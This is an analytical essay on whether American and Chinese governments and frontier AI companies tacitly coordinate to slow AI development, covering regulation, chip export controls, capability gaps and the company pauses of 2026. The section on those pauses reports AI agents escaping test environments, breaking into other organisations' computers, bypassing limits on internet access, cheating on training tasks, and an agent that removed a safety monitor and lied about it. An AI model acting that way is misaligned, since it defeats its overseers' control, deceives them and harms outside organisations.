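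Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that the administration had begun to decide which organisations could use new frontier models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approved private companies' releases. Both accounts could be technically true if officials make requests that companies think it unwise to refuse.

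A system that controls only the release of models could still slow training if developers expected it to reduce their income. A company that could sell its next model only to a few approved customers might not spend billions of dollars building it. An indefinite restriction might have that effect, but a nineteen-day one would be unlikely to.

### Bills that would reach training

Congress has considered stronger rules but has not passed them. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

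*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals from the autumn. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release, which would put the current informal system into law.

Only the draft SAFE AI Act deals directly with the pace of development. It would let the federal testing centre make companies set and observe limits on the inputs to development or "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Compute is one such input, so the centre could presumably limit the size of a training run. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The power to issue emergency halting orders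 would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

Anthropic's draft bill is much narrower. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if officials could foresee more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, in the near future. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Officials would also have to persuade a federal judge, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. Such a law would have prevented the June directive, at least in the form it took.

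Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, helped by widespread public concern about AI. They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a bill that Trump opposed would need votes from at least 11 Republican senators even if every Democrat supported it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports some bipartisan interest in frontier safety but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

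Beijing could see that American companies had to obey a published limit on growth, and could decide whether to match it. CCTV's principles before the September summit included proof that any rules applied equally to American companies, which a voluntary accord does little to provide.

### Does fear of the rival weaken the rules?

One explanation for the weakness of these rules is the rivalry itself. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, describes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. If both governments act on it, both end up with fewer safeguards and neither gains a lasting advantage. Abiri argues that the policy makes sense only if three premises hold, and he rejects all three.

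The first is that a lead gained by cutting rules will last. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread quickly, and that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If so, a lead won by removing safeguards will soon vanish, but the country may lack them for much longer. This is a good answer unless the race has a decisive finish, in which case even a short lead could be very valuable.

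Abiri disputes the second premise, that rules slow innovation substantially. He argues that good rules often help innovation, because companies invest more readily when they know what the law requires. But he acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and the effects of a car exhaust standard are a poor guide to the effects of a limit on AI training.

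China's experience seems to support him. Loke points out that DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K3 and other strong models appeared under the 2023 measures. But those measures barely regulate training, so the models' success shows only that a country can control content and still develop AI quickly. The Fable 5 shutdown was expensive for Anthropic, and its critics said it gave Chinese developers time to catch up. A rule that limited training would be more expensive still, because its purpose would be to slow development.

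The last premise is that speed adds more to national security than losing safeguards takes away. Abiri expects deregulation to worsen cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term. Later it could help more people build biological weapons, and eventually lead states to deploy systems they cannot control. The Trump administration has partly accepted the first concern, since its June order is about hacking, but it has done much less about the others.

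Abiri's objections concern whether deregulation is wise. Whether rivalry actually causes it is a separate matter, and on this the American record is mixed.

Trump has often cited the AI race when rejecting rules. In December 2025 he signed an order against state AI laws to ensure that the United States "wins the AI race", according to DWT (2025). Days earlier he wrote that America was beating all countries but would not for long if 50 states made rules, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s December Surprise Takes Aim at State AI Laws* (2025).

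Trump's refusal on 21 May 2026 to sign an earlier draft of the June order is stronger evidence, because it changed a specific text. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) recounts that he refused a few hours before the planned signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes him as saying he did not want anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release, and the final order reduced this to 30. Fear of losing the lead therefore weakened a rule that was already voluntary.

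Even here, competition with China may not have been the only reason. The Associated Press reports that Trump also sees the AI industry as a driver of the American stock market. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the technology industry had opposed stricter ideas, including a licensing system like the one for new medicines. Trump might have listened to these companies even without a foreign competitor.

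Several rules passed despite the argument that regulation would make America lose the AI race to China. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI made this argument in 2025, and the House voted for the ban, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. California and New York adopted their frontier laws later that year. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and DWT expected the states to challenge any concrete step against them. The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury 2026), but that law does not concern frontier training.

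Abiri could plausibly answer that these laws passed because they were mild, but mildness can have other causes. When Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill, his main objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by the risk of their uses.

China is harder to reconcile with the theory that rivalry discourages regulation. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, observes that China has been more aggressive than the United States in adopting AI laws, although its leaders also regard AI as a field of international competition. The Communist Party has its own reason to control what chatbots tell the public, and it has continued to do so despite the rivalry.

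Rivalry can also produce restrictions. Washington used export law against Fable 5 because it worried about what foreigners might do with the model, and Beijing has reportedly considered keeping its best models from foreigners too. Such measures limit foreign access but leave developers free to build better models. Rivalry therefore seems to discourage rules that would slow development at home more than it discourages regulation in general.

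### Orders that nobody publishes

Beijing may have more power to restrain its developers than the written law gives it. According to Graylin, the Chinese state now owns part of DeepSeek, and central and local governments are seeking shares in other AI start-ups. Local governments also provide companies with office space, some computing power and access to senior officials. Officials with this much influence could ask a company to postpone a training run without citing any rule.

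Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that China's current Five-Year Plan calls for "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let a technology develop and step in quickly once a concrete danger appears. She notes that this can lead to sharp swings. In November 2020, for example, Chinese regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin. The mildness of China's present AI rules is therefore a poor guide to what the state would do after a serious accident.

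It was public knowledge that Ant's shares had not begun trading. But if officials cancelled an unannounced training run, outsiders would see at most a late model, and they might blame a chip shortage.

The reports about export limits on models show how hard it is to learn about a policy still under discussion. Reuters and the Financial Times described meetings between officials and large technology companies, but the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to stop publishing their models' weights. He suggests that the laboratories may not yet know of the plan, that officials may disagree about it, or that the restriction may be narrower than a general ban on open weights. Executives might also be unwilling to tell a visiting American researcher about government pressure.

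Informal control also exists in the United States. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the American review framework was still unpublished in October 2026, and it was unclear which models it covered. Chinese analysts therefore face a similar problem in judging whether the US government is restraining its developers. They have more evidence, though, because American companies can publicly object to officials' requests, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in June. A Chinese developer would take a much greater risk by objecting publicly.

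Secrecy also limits how much such orders can help tacit coordination. If Beijing privately told its developers to delay their largest training runs for as long as American companies did the same, Washington could respond only after noticing the delay and understanding the condition. Beijing would therefore have to let some evidence of the order become public.

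## Chips, spending and the gap between American and Chinese models

No law or agreement caps training runs in either country, but developers could still be holding back without saying so. If they were doing much less than they could, their models should improve slowly and some of their money or chips should lie unused, which outsiders can partly measure.

### How fast the frontier is moving

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year in nearly a straight line. That month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The best non-reasoning models had improved by only 6 points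 a year. An earlier Epoch AI estimate dated the acceleration to April 2024, with gains of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after it.

The steady rise is evidence against any strong restraint that began in 2025 or early 2026. If the leading companies had halved their pace during that time, the line would have bent. But restraint that was there from the start would leave no bend. If reasoning models had made 20 points a year possible and caution had held developers to 14 ever since, the scores would look the same as they do now.

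The index is also too coarse to show a short pause. A month without progress would put a company about 1.2 points below the trend. The trend predicts a score of 164.5 for a new leading model in mid-August 2026, but Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval extends down to 161.2. A company could therefore have lost nearly three months of progress and still released a model within the expected range. If a company keeps its best model to itself, the index does not include it.

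Chinese models have improved almost as fast as American ones. The best Chinese score rose from 139.7 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, to 157.3 in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. That is about 12 points a year, compared with about 13 for the best American score over the same period.

### The distance between the two countries

A leader that is far ahead can pause alone and lose little, so the size of the American lead matters. Gan assumed a six-month lead in the model. Researchers usually measure the lead as the time since an American model first matched the best current Chinese model. Epoch AI has done this with its index. It has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly the same comparison because most leading Chinese models have open weights.

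The British and American governments have each run their own tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking ability. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government's testing centre, CAISI, also covers software, science and mathematics. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is a Chinese developer.

| Source | What it compares | Estimated lag |
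|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models on the index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models on the index | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 across several fields | About 6 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 across five fields | About 8 months |

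The size of the gap depends on the unit used to measure it. Open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points in 2026, which would take almost seven months to make up at 14 points a year, rather than four.

The gap in hacking ability has narrowed. UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from most of 2025. It warns that this does not show whether such models will soon match the large jump that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Kimi K3 had not matched that jump by July. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the model reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

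Kimi K3 did better on Epoch AI's general index. Its score falls between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March, so it was four to five months behind when it came out. Given the uncertainty in its score, the gap could be anywhere from three to seven months.

Other accounts find hardly any gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in one set of coding tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between the two countries' best models "has closed almost completely", and Caixin Global (2026) gives the report's figure as 2.7%.

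A model that is several months behind another can score almost as well on a test where all good models get nearly full marks. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98% on one set of school mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99%. On a programming test that CAISI keeps unpublished so that developers cannot train for it, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 78%.

These figures don't show whether Chinese developers are holding back, because a developer that learns from the leader's models can stay the same distance behind however fast the leader advances. Brookings notes that Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Brookings thinks this explains only part of China's progress. To the extent that it does, an American pause would slow Chinese developers too, because they would have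 no better model to learn from. Both countries would then slow down without any tacit coordination.

### Spending and computing power

American spending shows little sign of restraint. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings. Caixin Global puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, which counts money from private investors, not companies' planned spending. Neither figure has a fair Chinese equivalent, because private totals leave out Chinese state funding of AI companies.

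The compute behind individual models is easier to compare, because Epoch AI estimates it for models from both countries. The table shows some of these estimates alongside the models' latest scores on the index.

| Model | Developer | Year | Training compute (10^24 calculations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 2025 | 66 | 150 |
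| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 2025 | 15 | 144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | DeepSeek | 2025 | 3.8 | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |

Qwen3-Max, the largest of these Chinese training runs, used less compute than GPT-4 had two years earlier, and about a thirtieth as much as Grok 4. Epoch AI calls its estimates for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative, but even large errors would leave a wide gap. Yet four months after Grok 4, Kimi K2 Thinking scored within a point of it using less than 1% of the compute. An American official might conclude that China was hardly racing or that it was close behind, depending on whether they judged it by the size of its training runs or by its results.

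Heavy spending does not prove that American companies train models as fast as they can. They also need data centres to serve customers, and a company could build capacity now but delay the training run, as the Soviet Union prepared new nuclear tests while it was still observing its moratorium.

### What the export controls allow

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a powerful chip that was no longer its newest. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that it would judge each licence application for the H200 and similar chips, such as AMD's MI325X, separately, instead of presuming that it would refuse.

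Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions on H200 sales to China. These sales may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, and may not reduce the production capacity available to those customers. Buyers must pass checks, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the US government collects a 25% tariff on H200s that enter the country on their way to China.

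Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* that companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the US government licensed just over 879,000. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

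Beijing limited imports even of chips that the United States had approved for sale to China. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Beijing approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. But each company had to keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

By November several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Financial Express. The second number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales of the H200 and related chips to China, which were $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended in October. Spread over 600,000 chips, that is $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. The stock in Hong Kong may be smaller than reported, or Nvidia may not yet have counted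 most of it as sold.

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments to China, without giving a reason. The Commerce Department had announced its new rule on data centres abroad the previous day. Goel explains that Chinese companies had been using data centres in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia to train their models.

### What visitors heard in Shanghai

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, people who build Chinese models told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. One called them "less than H100", referring to the Nvidia chip before the H200. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese developers therefore still train their frontier models largely on Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation after the H200, through partners abroad. Engineers also spend much of their time adapting models to Chinese chips.

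Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting many of them. Its Atlas 950 system connects as many as 8,192 chips so they work almost like one computer. Graylin considers this an expensive but workable way to train models, though it does less to reduce the cost of running them. Huawei did not plan to deliver the full system until the last quarter of 2026.

Supporters of the controls can argue that they are meant to cause these delays. They also cite a projection made in Congress that China will not make a chip equal to the H200 until 2028. Critics answer that Chinese companies have responded to the controls by learning to train models abroad and use chips more efficiently, and that they will keep these skills even if Washington changes its policy. Graylin thinks the controls are a real burden that Chinese developers have not fully escaped at the frontier, but that tightening them further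 would achieve less and less.

Several people at the conference argued that the shortage also makes AI less safe, since a company with few chips will use fewer of them for testing. This is plausible, but the people who argued it want the controls lifted, and a company with more chips might use them to train a larger model instead. Wanting the controls lifted may also have led them to exaggerate how much the shortage slows them down.

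### Do Chinese developers speed up when they get more chips?

If a shortage of chips is slowing Chinese developers, we would expect them to take all the chips they can get and to progress faster with them. There is good evidence for the first prediction. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Alibaba sought about 950,000 chips and received permission for 75,000. A company that wanted to keep its AI programme small is unlikely to have asked for so many, although Alibaba also rents out computing power and may have wanted some for its customers.

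It's too early to tell whether the H200s have sped up any company's progress, because the first deliveries came only in August. Even 10,000 of them could add substantial training capacity. An H200 can perform about 10^15 calculations a second. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 chips would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 calculations in 100 days, more than twice the estimate for training Qwen3-Max. If the companies use their new chips for training, and a shortage of chips was holding them back, larger and better models should follow in 2027.

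Two models from the summer of 2026 offer a hint about whether a shortage of advanced chips holds Chinese developers back. According to Paul Triolo, Moonshot has allegedly used Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia, and Zhipu trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157 on Epoch AI's index in July, a month after GLM-5.2 scored 152. The company that allegedly had better chips got the higher score, as we would expect if the shortage matters. But the companies differ in other ways, and nobody has confirmed which chips Moonshot used for Kimi K3.

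Triolo expects Moonshot to keep its largest training runs on Nvidia chips for as long as it can get them, and to switch to Huawei's only when those prove reliable or the supply from Nvidia becomes too risky. The November rule on data centres abroad may help show whether a shortage of chips limits Chinese progress. If progress slows after companies lose those data centres, while their aims stay the same, the shortage would be the most likely cause.

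### A bargain over metals and technology

The two governments have made one explicit bargain over supplies their industries need. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking machines. The United States had just extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month and agreed to suspend both measures for a year.

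The truce was a form of mutual, conditional restraint, since either side could restore its controls if the other did. But the two governments agreed to it openly, and it limited the harm each did to the other's supplies, not the development of AI. It kept materials and technology moving, which helped both countries build AI quickly.

Trump's decision on the H200 came a few weeks later and seems to have been motivated more by commercial interest, though Beijing could have read it as another conciliatory step. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months, arguing that a ban would help Nvidia's Chinese competitors. Kessler defended the new policy as good for the American technology industry. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that he later pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

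The conditions on the sales also protected American development by reserving production capacity for American customers, which the Commerce Department had no need to do if it wanted them to slow down. Selling chips to a rival speeds up the rival's programme without slowing one's own. The sales could be part of a bargain in which China held back in return, but neither government has described such an exchange.

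Beijing's response doesn't suggest that it saw the H200 as a valuable concession either, since it kept most of the chips out. The Chinese participants Graylin met in Shanghai asked most often for Washington to take companies such as Alibaba and Tencent off its blacklists. They also wanted access to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of advanced chips.

### Choice or necessity?

Brookings describes China's approach as a different bet on AI, in which companies compete to make AI efficient, get it widely used and build it into physical products such as cars and robots. Chinese developers have become skilled at designing models that need fewer chips. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, uses only some of its parts to process each piece of text. Quantisation stores a model's numbers less precisely, which can halve the memory the model needs.

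Efficiency lets a developer build a more capable model with the same chips, so it is not a form of restraint. China's slower pace at the frontier would be a choice only if its companies and officials preferred wide use of AI even when they had the resources to build the largest models too.

The chip trade suggests that Chinese companies and their government are acting for different reasons. Alibaba's request for almost a million chips is consistent with companies training smaller models because they lack chips. Beijing chose to limit imports, but it did so to protect Chinese chipmakers. It probably wasn't trying to make companies train smaller models, since the limits left them free to use many of the H200s abroad.

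As Chinese chips improve, it should become clearer whether Chinese developers were economising by necessity or by choice. If they use a larger supply to train much bigger models, they were economising because they had to. If they put most of the new chips into serving customers and running robots while American models pull further ahead, they were probably economising by choice. The timing of chip imports might be a sign of tacit coordination, for instance if Beijing kept the H200s in Hong Kong during an American pause and let them in soon after training resumed.

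## The company pauses of 2026 and what rivals did next

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held back some of their work. These pauses are the closest thing to a direct test of tacit coordination, because outsiders can compare each company's stated reasons with what its rivals did in the same weeks. Most of the pauses followed incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests or broke into other organisations' computers.

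Several pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. This training goes wrong when the model finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task, for instance by cheating on a test. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both traced part of their trouble to the practice tasks, called environments, used in this training.

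| Company | Date | Stated trigger | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | After the July break-in, announced 18 August | The break-in at Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Same period | The break-in and the hacking ability of its next model, Astra | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
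| OpenAI | 7 August | Astra's hacking ability | Parts of Astra's development, and its release | Until early September |
| Anthropic | After 30 July | Three break-ins during tests | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Over by 31 August |
| Anthropic | After 30 July | The same break-ins | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some |
| Meta | Known by 15 September | Safety and security concerns | Release of a Muse model | Unknown |
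| OpenAI | September | A model got round limits on its internet access | Training and testing of its most capable models | Unknown |
| OpenAI | Reported 28 September | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic | November | A higher internal standard, no incident | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January |
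| Anthropic | Announced 30 November | A need to detect misuse better | General release of new frontier models | Until detection improves |

As far as outsiders can tell, no company made its pause conditional on what a rival did. OpenAI explained its summer pauses in two posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and neither cites a competitor's conduct as a reason to stop or restart. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg cited Meta's delay while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

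### What stopped and what continued

No company stopped altogether. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller training runs and tests continued during OpenAI's August pause. Right after the break-in, OpenAI had barred its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let projects resume one at a time as each met new security rules.

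Since the pause, OpenAI has monitored what its strongest models do during training, and it estimates that the monitoring needs about 20% as much compute as the activity it checks. A permanent overhead of this kind can slow development as much as a short pause, but it attracts less attention.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a program the company built, which blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment. The company had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review.

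OpenAI's September pause was broader, covering both training and testing of the most capable models. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* links the pause to an internal model that bypassed safeguards and reached the internet. It is unclear when the pause ended.

During its November delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some of its senior technical leaders (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). It also set up restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft. If Anthropic had only wanted to look cautious, it could have announced a delay without moving senior staff.

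### What rivals did in the same weeks

Rivals kept releasing models. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026), and DeepSeek released an experimental version of V4 Flash on 21 August, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic’s Opus 4.8* (2026). Moonshot had released Kimi K3 in July. Xiaomi had released MiMo-V2.6-Pro by 22 September, when SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) compared it with other open-weight models.

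Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, days after OpenAI's second pause became public (9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). It released four Gemini 4 models from mid-October to 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The last came out in the month Anthropic had been due to start pretraining. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors. Anthropic and OpenAI both cited that prospect as a reason to slow down.

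None of this shows whether DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Moonshot, Google or xAI changed their training. If DeepSeek's managers had read OpenAI's announcement on 18 August and cancelled a large training run that afternoon, V4 Flash could still have come out three days later, because the company had already trained it. Outsiders would notice the cancelled run only months later, when the model it should have produced did not appear.

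ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says that OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their best models for months, while there is evidence that Chinese developers rush theirs out. A Chinese model released in August may therefore have been trained more recently than an American model released the same week.

A delay in pretraining is especially hard to see in releases. OpenAI has published figures for how well its models learned to predict text during pretraining. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all the progress between the two models came from later stages of training. Anthropic could similarly keep improving its existing models through the spring of 2027, and its releases might not show the delay. Its halt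 to general releases, by contrast, makes the company look slower even if internal work continues at the same speed.

### Did anyone hold back because a rival did?

Tacit coordination predicts visible restraint that ends if the rival does not reciprocate. Events in August 2026 offer a fairly clear test of this. On 14 August, Anthropic published a report concluding that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the report's safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its work (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). If its restraint had depended on Anthropic's, OpenAI would have had reason to resume work then. But it kept its largest run on hold for ten more days and restarted it after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

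Anthropic was also holding back, or had recently done so. It had stopped its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after the July incidents, but this became public only at the end of August (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)), so it could not have reassured OpenAI during the two pauses. OpenAI's pause was a little easier to see, because Altman had said by 30 July that the break-in had forced the company to pause training.

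Anthropic had held back even less visibly in the spring. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them, and over 10% had problems. It also moved about 150 engineers from products to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic described the freeze at length in August, after it was over, whereas a company that wanted rivals to follow its example would have told them at the time.

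Anthropic writes that OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted it to investigate its own tests, which is how it found its three incidents. Both companies then built tools to catch a misbehaving model within minutes or sooner. Anthropic was learning from OpenAI's accident rather than reciprocating its restraint, since it would have had the same reason to investigate if OpenAI had carried on training.

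The November pause is harder to reconcile with tacit coordination. Anthropic postponed pretraining while Google was releasing one Gemini 4 model after another. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race between companies a few months apart, so he evidently knew the delay could set Anthropic back. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its own safety progress by January, whatever its rivals did.

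OpenAI also described its September decision as one it took alone. In a blog post of 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that the pause had a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). A company can hardly make its restraint conditional on its rivals' restraint if it cannot tell whether they are holding back.

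Caution does not fully explain OpenAI's conduct. On 1 September the company reported that Astra had not tried to attack off-limits systems in tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, and called it its most aligned model so far. Within weeks another internal model had got round the limits on its internet access. In October OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The published record fits two explanations. OpenAI may have overestimated its safeguards in August, or it may have been racing, resuming too early because competitors were moving and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

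### Conditions that the companies wrote down

The companies' policies and proposals are better evidence than the pauses of what each would do if rivals slowed. Anthropic had once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In February 2026 it weakened this commitment so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

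This condition depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, whereas tacit coordination would require a condition about what its rivals are doing. A rival's pause could still help meet Anthropic's condition. Suppose Anthropic is one month ahead of OpenAI and would regard four months as a significant lead. If OpenAI stopped for three months and Anthropic continued, Anthropic would be four months ahead and its policy would allow a pause. Any pause by Anthropic would then have resulted from OpenAI's, but only after Anthropic had used OpenAI's pause to extend its lead.

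If every company adopted this rule, only the leader could have to pause, and in a close race no company would. Amodei said that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's November delay therefore went beyond what the rule required, which makes the policy a poor predictor of what Anthropic does.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, published on 28 July, came closer to promising reciprocity. Its 1,134 original signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and included Amodei, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The count later rose to 1,224, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open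 Letter*).

The letter's signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but the letter does not commit anyone to doing so. The signatories said that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from acting alone.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) interprets this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which no laboratory can risk slowing down first. The signatories' position fits equally well with a stag hunt, in which each side will slow down if it is confident the others will. A tool that verifies a slowdown might be enough in a stag hunt, but a prisoner's dilemma would also require a penalty for cheating. OpenAI did slow down first, either a few weeks later or before the article appeared, so the dilemma can apply only to pauses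 much longer than two weeks.

Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, set out three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they could check whether it follows its own safety practices.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
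- The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone. Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, while Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Altman's promise is still the best example of reciprocal unilateral measures between the two companies, because it matched Anthropic's commitment. But the measure lets outsiders inspect a company without slowing it down. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect, as Coe and Vaynman would expect.

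The second step is legally awkward. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, presumably because competition law limits what rival companies may agree to do. The law allows firms to watch and match each other, so tacit coordination might be the only joint restraint available to American companies without a new law. They would, however, have to make their pauses much easier to observe than they did in 2026.

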